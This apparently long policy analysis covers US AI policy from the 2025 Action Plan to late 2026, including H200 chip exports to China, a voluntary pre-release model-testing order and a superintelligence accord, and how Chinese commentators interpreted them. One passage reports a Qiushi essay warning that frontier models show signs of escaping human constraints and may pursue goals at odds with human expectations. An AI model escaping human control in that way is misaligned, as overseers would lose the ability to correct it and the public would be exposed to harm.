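Defenders of the plan argue that the United States must lead in AI to make it safe. At a September 2025 hearing, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), Senator Ted Cruz argued that the leading nation's values will shape how the world governs AI, and that a Chinese victory would risk an order "built on surveillance and coercion". Some specialists in AI risk also liked the plan. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told the newsletter Transformer that people had received the plan well because it treats safety and innovation as compatible (*Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*). LawAI welcomed the plan's recommendations on evaluations, security at AI companies and AI incident response.

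The Action Plan supports the claim that the government would keep its capacity for testing. The White House gave CAISI more work and told agencies to recruit leading AI researchers. But CAISI was to test models "in partnership with" their developers, and the plan has no provision for what should happen if a model turns out to be dangerous. Biden's order had no such provision either, but it did require companies to report their results.

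The argument that leadership brings safety assumes that the leader will use some of its lead to be careful. The White House named no danger that would make it delay a model, and no lead large enough to let it relax. Publishing such conditions might help China exploit them, but keeping them secret would also hide any such restraint from China.

Critics object partly to the plan's tone and partly to its omissions. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz approved of most of the substance but saw a "Full Racing Mindset" in the opening and thought many provisions had little force. Transformer noted that the plan avoids discussing artificial general intelligence, and quoted a complaint that it was a "missed opportunity" to discuss losing control of AI. At the Senate hearing, Tammy Baldwin called for clear guardrails. She also doubted the administration was serious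 about leading, because it had cancelled more than $800 million in National Science Foundation grants and $8.9 billion in health research grants.

The plan contains no restraint towards China, as its critics say, but it does not rule out restraint later. In the passage on red tape, the White House called AI too important to smother in bureaucracy "at this early stage", and accepted that states may pass "prudent laws". Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that he could have included more about what to do when AI becomes frightening. He left it out partly because the administration had little interest in the subject, and partly because he thought rules for AI developers should ideally come from Congress.

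## Did US conduct match the race framing?

US conduct matched the race framing only partly. In the 16 months after it published the Action Plan, the Trump administration let American companies sell fairly powerful AI chips to China, the rival it had promised to beat. It also invited developers to let the government examine frontier models before release. A government that cared only about speed would probably have done neither. But these steps didn't slow American developers' training, and when the heads of three leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump dismissed the idea.

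### Chip exports, January 2025 to November 2026

The Commerce Department issued its AI diffusion rule in January 2025, a week before Biden left office. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule aimed to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted safety and security conditions. It kept tight controls on sales to China, let about 18 close allies buy chips almost freely, and capped the number most other countries could buy.

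Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The department argued that the rule stifled innovation and gave dozens of friendly countries second-tier status.

The suspension also left a gap in licensing. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favors strict controls, Commerce acknowledged a year later that it had allowed Chinese firms to buy high-end AI components without a license for more than a year. This looks more like an oversight than a decision, so anyone in Beijing who took it for a concession was probably mistaken.

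Trump's officials also changed course on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with the October 2023 export limits. In April 2025 they told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 there, which stopped sales. In July, nine days before the Action Plan came out, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China.

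On 8 December 2025, after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump announced that he would allow sales of a much stronger Nvidia chip, the H200. The government rates chips by total processing performance, which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its rating is

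1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

The H20 has a rating of about 2,400, and the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell line, about 36,000.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put Trump's decision into effect on 15 January. Until then, officials had presumed they would refuse licenses for such chips. They now review applications case by case for chips rated below 21,000, which covers the H200 and, just barely, AMD's MI325X, but not the B200.

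An exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay chip deliveries to American customers and that a laboratory in the United States will test the exports. For each product, it may ship China at most half as many units as it has shipped for use in the United States. If Nvidia had supplied 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could sell up to 300,000 to China. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that chips entering the country for testing would presumably incur a new 25% tariff, so the government would again take a share.

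*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Commerce had approved about ten Chinese buyers by July. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that month that "very few" chips had shipped. Reluctance in Washington was probably not the main reason. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter describe Kessler pressing his staff to approve the sales faster.

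Beijing was also limiting the flow of H200s. In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that each company had to keep most of its US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China.

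Sales then grew quickly and stopped. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a Reuters report, puts Nvidia's licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China but did not explain why. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) notes that Nvidia also left these sales out of its forecast for the next quarter.

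The day before Kress spoke, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, this time for data centers outside China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule meant to stop companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes from training advanced models on American chips abroad. Data centers and exporters must find out who owns and controls their customers. Sellers also need new licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get these licenses. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

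It is hard to say how far strategy explains the rule's timing. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) notes that Trump was preparing for talks with Xi. Jensen Huang, the Nvidia chief executive who had lobbied for H200 sales, had also just resigned in a scandal that drew attention to Nvidia's deals with the company Megaspeed, some of whose chips may have reached China. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule "long-awaited" but also saw it as a sign that Huang's troubles were affecting policy. Perhaps officials were already preparing the rule and the scandal helped get it released.

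As of early December 2026, American companies still cannot export Blackwell chips directly to China. They can apply to sell H200-class chips there, although Nvidia has stopped shipping them. They also face stricter checks on data centers elsewhere that might serve Chinese customers.

Counting only these main decisions, Washington tightened its chip controls three times and loosened them three times in 22 months. The Commerce Department can move this fast because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it change export rules without seeking public comment. An export rule is therefore not much harder to reverse than an executive order.

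### Why sell chips to a rival?

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued at a hearing in January 2026 that a country that wanted only to stay ahead would not sell its rival the means to catch up. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports his warning that China would probably overtake the United States in the "AI arms race" if Nvidia could sell to it freely.

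Selling chips is not restraint either, because the seller gives up none of its own capability. Suppose American developers have 10 units of computing power and Chinese developers have 2. If an American company sells China 1 more unit that no American customer was waiting for, the American advantage falls from 5 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1, and the combined total rises from 12 units to 13. The United States could reach the same ratio by cutting its own computing power to 6.7 units, but the total would fall to 8.7. Both policies narrow the American lead, but the sale speeds up AI development overall, while the cut slows it down.

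The sales make more sense if winning means having the largest market share, the meaning that also best fits the Action Plan. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the January rule, Kessler said selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had argued in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. On this view, Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips will keep buying them, and Chinese chipmakers will lose the revenue they need to improve.

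Critics reply that China intends to replace American chips no matter what the United States sells it. FDD argues that the H200s ease a shortage, giving China time to finish switching to its own chips. Beijing's decision to keep most of the permitted chips off the mainland supports the critics, since a government content to depend on Nvidia would probably not have done so.

The sales offer Beijing little reassurance. Nvidia profits from them and the US government collects a share, so a president who intended to exploit an American lead might also approve them. Trump's officials also told Americans that the policy protected the country's advantage. In the January rule, they cited the need to maintain "technological superiority" and said the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

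### The signing that Trump cancelled

The administration took an interest in unreleased frontier models because it feared cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that seemed able to find security flaws in software used around the world, and gave access only to a small group of partners. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell soon called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model. In May the government made agreements with AI developers to test models before release. Biden's AI Safety Institute had signed similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

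The White House then planned to go further with an executive order, and several companies were due to send executives to the Oval Office for the signing on 21 May. Trump called off the signing because he did not like the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before the developer released it to other partners. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit. The one other notable change BGR found was that officials also had to consult the Commerce Secretary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* also links the postponement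 to worries about American competitiveness. If that was the reason, concern about the race cut the maximum review period by two thirds but did not prevent the review.

### What the June order asks for

Much of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending computer networks. Section 3, on frontier models, gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

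Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for these models. A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days, then work with it to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early. Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer than the 30-day review that news reports often describe. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models.

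| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force on developers | Compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act | None, since taking part is voluntary |
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | Cyber capabilities, which the NSA judges with classified tests |
| Information given | Training plans, security measures and red-team results | Access to the model itself for up to 30 days |
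| Power to block a release | None | None, and section 3(c) rules out licensing |

Trump's order is legally weaker than Biden's, but the government could learn more from it about a particular model, because officials can examine the model themselves instead of reading the developer's account. Its trigger also avoids one weakness of the 2023 order, which used computation as a rough proxy for danger. Trump's order covers only cyber capabilities, though, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon would not qualify.

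The White House was anxious to avoid comparisons with Biden. It posted on social media that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", and its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contrasted the order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" and promised that the United States would continue "to dominate globally". Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* described the final text as friendlier to industry than leaked drafts had suggested. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* described a slight shift away from Trump's hands-off approach. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the policy but complained to the Associated Press that the administration was redoing "something it hastily dismantled in its first year".

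### Is the testing really voluntary?

The order is voluntary on paper. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, points out that developers who stay out face no penalties. It describes the order partly as a continuation of the Biden White House's approach in 2023, when leading developers voluntarily promised to test their systems before release. It also describes the order as light-touch compared with the European Union's AI Act, which imposes binding duties on developers, backed by fines.

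In practice, a large developer may find it hard to refuse. Levi and colleagues warn that companies that stay out could be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts, federal cybersecurity resources or a place among the trusted partners. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, summarizes the prospect as "Voluntary today, baseline tomorrow," because once most competitors take part, the rest face informal pressure and reputational risk. Because the tests are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether a model will qualify. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, but told the Associated Press that the NSA director's discretion could help the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was in dispute with, such as Anthropic.

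I put more weight on this second reading when it comes to access. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order on the day Trump signed it, so a refusal by any of them would now be conspicuous.

But even compulsory testing would not necessarily slow AI development. The order does not specify what officials should do if a test goes badly, and a developer can release its model after 30 days whatever the government found. The wait delays only the release, so a company can spend the month training its next model. Chinese officials also cannot check how seriously the Americans take the tests, because the benchmarks are classified and developers hand over their models under confidentiality rules.

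### The president and the call to slow down

In September 2026, Trump had a more direct chance to show restraint. On 11 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company and its rivals must slow down. He promised outside evaluators access inside Anthropic and asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match this, and Elon Musk, who leads xAI, agreed too. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that 1,134 employees of AI labs had already signed a letter in July asking the government to build the means to pace development.

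Two days later, reporters asked Trump about this at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He replied that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said "we can put guardrails", but added that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen".

These were casual remarks, and Trump did not address the antitrust waiver. But he had given the same reason when he cancelled the signing in May, so he had already acted on it once. His answer is also more informative than the Action Plan's failure to mention slowing down, because companies that stood to lose much from a slower pace were asking for one. He could not easily object that the government would be forcing it on an unwilling industry, and he objected instead that it would endanger the American lead.

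On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and that the accord followed the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing". *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) says the measures include internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

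Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it is not legally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. The signatories disagreed about what it had achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who still advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for binding rules later.

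Trump also signed an executive order that day replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It is not a safety measure, although the shared vocabulary makes it easy to confuse with the accord. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but Commerce's November chip rule uses "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors" for the same kinds of AI chips as before. A translator in Beijing who missed the change might think the United States had announced a breakthrough.

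The accord fits the pattern of the June order. Trump was willing to have intelligence officials and outside auditors examine American models, so the race framing did not rule out testing. But he accepted a 30-day review only after rejecting a draft that allowed 90 days, and neither the order nor the accord limits how fast a company may train its next model.

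## How have Chinese officials and scholars read these changes?

Chinese officials and scholars who comment publicly on American AI policy have seen little restraint in it under Biden or Trump, so they do not describe Trump's 2025 changes as abandoning restraint. Most describe a government that wants to stay ahead whichever party is in power. Some add that Americans invoke safety to protect their lead, and others attribute the changes to US domestic politics.

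### How much each kind of source can show

Foreign Ministry spokespeople give the government's agreed position, so their statements have more authority than anything else discussed here. The statements show what the leadership wants foreigners to hear, but they are a poor guide to which American policies officials have studied closely, because spokespeople are usually answering reporters' questions.

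The Communist Party uses *Qiushi*, the theory journal of its Central Committee, to explain its thinking to officials. The armed forces have their own newspapers, which cover foreign militaries. *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid in the *People's Daily* group, is bolder in tone and a weaker guide to policy. An article in any of these outlets shows that editors considered its view acceptable to print, and sometimes that the Party wants that view to spread, though the leaders may privately doubt it.

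University scholars are further from power, but some have access to it. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) does research for the Foreign Ministry and other ministries. Since 2019 it has also held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a collection of essays on AI in China and the United States. The published work of CISS scholars is therefore useful evidence of the advice officials may be getting. But they may tell ministries things they do not publish, and their English-language work is partly meant to persuade Americans.

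Statements by individual commentators mainly show the range of permitted debate. All these sources may also become harder to interpret as the Party's 2027 leadership transition approaches. Damien Ma warned in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Spring and Autumn of Chinese Politics* (2026) that domestic politics will influence Beijing's behavior more than usual before the transition.

### Continuity from Obama to Trump

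Published Chinese comment on Biden's 2023 order is hard to find. Global Times' *Biden signs executive order on AI regulation* (2023), which came out the day after the signing, reported that Chinese observers thought the rules narrow-minded and feared they would turn AI into a political tool.

Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, highlighted a promise to counter adversaries' military use of AI. It came from the White House's summary of the order, in a description of the national security memorandum that Biden signed a year later. Wang also contrasted the American vow to keep leading in AI with China's rules on generative AI, which he thought emphasized public benefit and risk prevention more. Liu Gang, an economist at the Nankai Institute of Economics, was milder. He called both countries' rules general guidance and said that laws were still needed to restrain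 the technology's users.

Neither man discussed the duty to report safety tests as a limit on American developers. Global Times ended the article with a complaint about the chip controls that Washington had just tightened, presenting the order and the controls as parts of one story. However, two experts chosen by a nationalist paper are weak evidence of what Beijing thought.

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, made the clearest case for continuity in *Behind America's New AI Policy* (2025). She wrote that the Trump administration, like Biden's, sees AI as a key technology for national security and economic competitiveness, and aims to keep America's technological leadership and win the global competition. She thought their methods differed, and described Trump's as deregulation, faster data center construction, and domestic chip manufacturing. She called the change of approach "a fundamental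 ideological shift" towards putting progress ahead of precaution.

Her examples of the Biden-era rules that Trump wanted to remove are diversity requirements and environmental limits on data centers. She says little about American safety policy, and mentions neither the reports on safety tests that Trump cancelled nor the Action Plan's provisions for testing frontier models.

Xiao also offered a domestic explanation, arguing that Trump's policy reflects the ideas of the "tech right", a movement of conservative entrepreneurs and investors in Silicon Valley who favor markets and deregulation. She credited David Sacks with a central role in drafting the plan and counted Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel among the other influences. She seems to have meant that the tech right changed only the methods of American policy, which would reconcile this explanation with her point about continuity.

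In an essay for Xiao and colleagues' collection, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University traced an American strategy for artificial general intelligence (AI that can learn and reason across many fields) from an Obama-era report through Trump's first term to the Action Plan. He left out the 2023 order. He also counted the Action Plan as one of four executive orders of July 2025, and linked Stargate, a data center project that Trump announced, to an order Biden had signed a week earlier. These small slips suggest that a scholar looking for a long-term strategy may not care much which president signed a document or what legal force it has.

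Xiao seems to have changed her emphasis by 2026. Shortly before Trump visited Beijing in May, she wrote that American policy had moved in recent years from "innovation governance" to "strategic competition", and that talk of winning the race now dominated the American debate. This is consistent with the idea that the United States gave something up, but she did not say which president was responsible or mention any particular order.

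### China's own action plan

The Chinese government released its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It addressed the plan to all countries and gave the United Nations a central role. The plan called for shared digital infrastructure, open-source development, common standards, help for developing countries, and more work on assessing AI risks. Like the American plan, it is not legally binding, and it does not require Chinese developers to slow down.

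The release came three days after the American one, but it was probably not a reply. Trump's order of January 2025 had set a deadline that fell on 22 July, and the organizers in Shanghai had fixed their conference date in advance. Such a document also takes much longer than three days to prepare. The release is better evidence of how China wants to present itself than of how its officials read the American text.

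The contrast with "Winning the Race" was still useful to Beijing, and officials have continued to draw it. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization, which was established in Shanghai in 2026. That July, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI, Sun Xiaobo, told reporters that China had "advanced the implementation" of its plan (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

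The ministry's remarks about the United States in the same period were mostly complaints about rivalry and pressure. In April 2026 its spokesperson Guo Jiakun rejected American accusations that China had taken AI laboratories' intellectual property, and urged the United States to stop its "technological coercion" (Xinhua, *China urges US to stop technological coercion*, 2026). In June, when a reporter asked about Western claims that AI had become a contest between China and the United States, the ministry replied that AI should not become a domain of confrontation among major powers (Zhao, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*, 2026). The ministry did not object in either case to how fast American companies were developing AI.

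### The military press on Trump's June order

The most detailed Chinese reading of a single American order appeared on 15 June 2026 in *China National Defense News*, a newspaper for the armed forces. Wang (2026), *美发布新版人工智能行政令*, discusses the order in which Trump invited developers to let the government test frontier models. The editors illustrated the article with photographs of an American combat drone, an uncrewed ship and self-driving army vehicles, although much of the order is about defending computer networks.

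The writer, Wang Daning, called the order a compromise between putting innovation first and worrying about national security. Wang wrote that Trump had dropped the broader regulation of the Biden years but kept a way for the government to monitor the most capable models. Wang saw a real change in how Washington regulates AI, but did not present the older approach as restraint towards China.

He also argued that the order still served the goal of American AI hegemony. One of his two main reasons was that choosing "trusted partners" to receive new models early would create a certification system under American control and export American safety standards through a closed circle of members. This reading goes well beyond the order's text, which sets up no international certification.

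Wang's other, stronger reason is that the order gives a leading role to the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department. He saw this as the start of an "AI military-industrial complex" that would keep access to frontier models under government control. An agency that tests a model's ability to break into networks learns things it could use for attack as well as defense.

Much of the article is about American domestic politics. Wang cited polls in which about 70% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 51% were pessimistic about it, and argued that Trump wanted to calm this hostility. He described a split between Republicans who wanted to remove every rule and those who wanted more oversight, and thought the word "voluntary" allowed both sides to accept the order. He also reported doubts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, about whether the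 government had enough staff to run the scheme. His military readers got a fairly full account of the American debate, along with the claim about hegemony.

Some individual commentators made similar points about divisions in Washington. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on trends in AI and its governance, Zhou (2026) wrote that the United States was tightening national control over AI and adjusting its traditional laissez-faire policy. Zhou cited foreign press reports that American forces had used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran, while the Pentagon had listed Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Zhou took this as a sign of deep contradictions within the government over who controls the technology.

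According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the scholar Jiang Yuhao argued that heavy American spending on AI had done little for productivity outside the technology sector, and that replacing the term "artificial intelligence" would not solve this problem.

### "Fear-mongering"

When the heads of leading American AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, the Foreign Ministry seemed to dismiss the whole idea. On 14 September, the ministry's Guo Jiakun told reporters that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. The English version, Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), gives no prompt for the remark except the executives' call, so a reader would naturally conclude that Guo was calling their warnings about AI fear-mongering.

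The Chinese version gives a different impression. Wu and Cao's *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), also written for Xinhua, includes the full question, in which the reporter mentioned Dario Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security. Guo's Chinese phrase means "spreading threat narratives", which could refer to the threat from AI, the threat from China, or both. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presented the remark as a reply to the proposal to hold China back, which seems the more likely meaning given the question.

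Guo was answering a question about private executives, not assessing US government policy. Forlini reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) that Trump also rejected a slowdown in a social media post the same day.

State media were more explicit about motives. According to *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2026), *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War script" hidden behind a voice of reason. *Global Times* and *China Daily* both objected to the sequence, in which the United States would first hold Chinese companies back with export controls and then use its lead to build a global safety regime. They also accused American companies of smearing China to justify huge spending and keep out smaller American competitors.

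This is the clearest support for the reading that safety is a cover for keeping a lead. Amodei's essay gave that reading some basis. He had said that America's ability to slow down depended on its lead over the Chinese Communist Party, and had called for tighter chip controls to protect that lead. Suspicion of his motives extended beyond state media. Forlini quotes Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong, who called the letter an attempt to "hang on to a vanishing market lead".

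Forlini also wrote that Xi had rejected a slowdown, but her only evidence was Guo's remark. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the consultancy DGA, told her that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models. Sheehan and Zhuang found more skepticism than outright rejection in China's technology and policy circles. American calls in June and July for a slowdown had drawn some press coverage but no official attack. The attacks in September were mostly about how Amodei had described China.

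In private conversations, some influential people in Chinese AI policy told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in slowing development as one response. Such conversations may be closer than editorials to what leaders hear. But the speakers are anonymous, and they knew they were talking to researchers at an American think tank.

The ministry's tone also followed the diplomatic calendar. American policy on frontier models had hardly changed in the twelve days before 26 September, but that day, two days after the date set for Trump's meeting with Xi, the ministry answered a question about Trump's new term for AI with unusual courtesy. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that the ministry "attaches importance" to the new term.

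### The *Qiushi* essay on human survival

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi* published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on how to meet the challenges of global AI governance. In a sentence that attracted attention abroad, the essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and that this could threaten human survival.

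Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post (jacquesthibs, 2026), reports his judgment along with reasons for caution. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing AI development. The translation is also uncertain, because *zhineng baofa* can mean an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, but some Chinese readers take it more loosely as a burst of progress in AI.

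The editors stood by the warning. On 27 November the journal's website repeated it word for word in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a reprint of the first part of the essay. The rest of the essay draws heavily on a July speech in which Xi called for greater awareness of risk and for keeping AI safe and controllable, but Xi's quoted words do not go as far as warning of human extinction.

The subject was not new to Party media either. In January the *People's Daily* commentator Peng Fei had discussed why the world was paying attention to superintelligence with Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026). The *Qiushi* warning carries more weight than the views of an outside expert speaking for himself, because it appears in an essay that sets out the Party's position on governance.

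The essay's recommendations are a better guide to policy than its most alarming sentence. Qing Yuan advised countries to build trust first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. A government that expected an intelligence explosion soon would probably not leave frontier models until later. Qing Yuan also wanted to give industry reasonable room to experiment while keeping AI under human control.

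His reading of American policy is familiar, though he did not name the United States. He blamed "certain countries" for treating too much of AI as a security matter, repeatedly imposing export controls, and forming small groups outside the United Nations. In his view, this had damaged trust between the great powers and delayed cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. In his account, the danger is real, and American export policy is one of the obstacles to dealing with it.

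The essay appeared three days before Xi met Trump at a summit in Shenzhen. The timing may have been deliberate, though the essay ran in a regular issue of *Qiushi*, which comes out twice a month on fixed dates. According to jacquesthibs, Trump said after the meeting that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, while China's record of the meeting was short and gave little detail.

### Did anyone take American safety policy as sincere?

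None of these writers described Biden's 2023 order or Trump's testing scheme as a sincere attempt to hold back for China's benefit. Others may have done so in less prominent Chinese publications or in confidential advice to officials. A few scholars did accept other American steps, or American fears, as sincere.

Xiao wrote in 2026 that, in years of expert talks, she had found that Americans and Chinese worried about much the same dangers. She accepted that the American experts were sincere but criticized Washington for treating China as a rival in everything to do with AI. Her colleague Sun Chenghao was more hopeful about the governments. He pointed to the first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the agreement between Biden and Xi that November to keep nuclear weapons under human control, and a promise of further cooperation after Trump met Xi in Busan in 2025. He concluded that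 both American parties see a need to keep working with China on AI, and thought that Trump's wish to look like a "peace president" might help.

Qi Haotian of Peking University came closest to treating American restraint as real, but only in military AI. He credited the United States with partly building limits into its institutions through Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon rule on autonomous weapons. The rule requires designers to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and some weapons need senior approval before development and again before deployment. Qi thought the American principles did not fundamentally conflict with China's.

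He wrote that senior American officers had tried to signal restraint. He doubted that the signals would achieve much, because neither country will show weakness in military AI and each sees the other's new deployments as pressure to catch up. In his view, both want to use the technology to shift the balance in their own favor and are not acting only out of mutual fear.

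## What should a careful observer in Beijing infer?

A careful observer should conclude that the United States wants to stay ahead in AI whichever party governs, which is roughly what Chinese commentators already think. It is much less clear whether Washington would hold back if China did. The Action Plan and the revocation of Executive Order 14110 are weak evidence either way, because an administration open to mutual restraint might well have taken both steps.

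### Four explanations

If Washington seeks dominance under either party, an observer would expect both presidents to have kept advanced chips from China, defended safety work as useful in competition, and let American developers train as fast as they liked. Biden and Trump mostly did. Even in the June 2026 order inviting developers to share frontier models with the government, Trump wanted to enhance "our global AI dominance". The H200 sales to China count against this explanation unless dominance means market share, in which case Beijing can infer much less from it about whether Washington would accept limits on military uses.

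The weakest of the four explanations is that American restraint towards China is real but partisan. If it were right, Biden should have given up some American capability and Trump should have taken it back. But Biden's 2023 order limited nobody's training, and Trump left Biden's national security memorandum in place for more than 16 months. Republicans did promise to repeal the 2023 order, and Trump did so on his first day. Senator Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, complained that the June order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). But protecting Americans is different from holding back against China.

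The changes may instead reflect domestic politics and have little to do with China. In that case, new presidents would cancel orders in batches, and the details of policy would depend on lobbying and scandals at home. Trump cancelled the 2023 order along with 77 other documents, in an order whose purpose section did not mention China. Lennett describes an overnight pressure campaign involving Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks before Trump called off the May 2026 signing. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Domestic politics is a weaker explanation for the chip controls, because both presidents kept most of them even though they reduced powerful American companies' sales.

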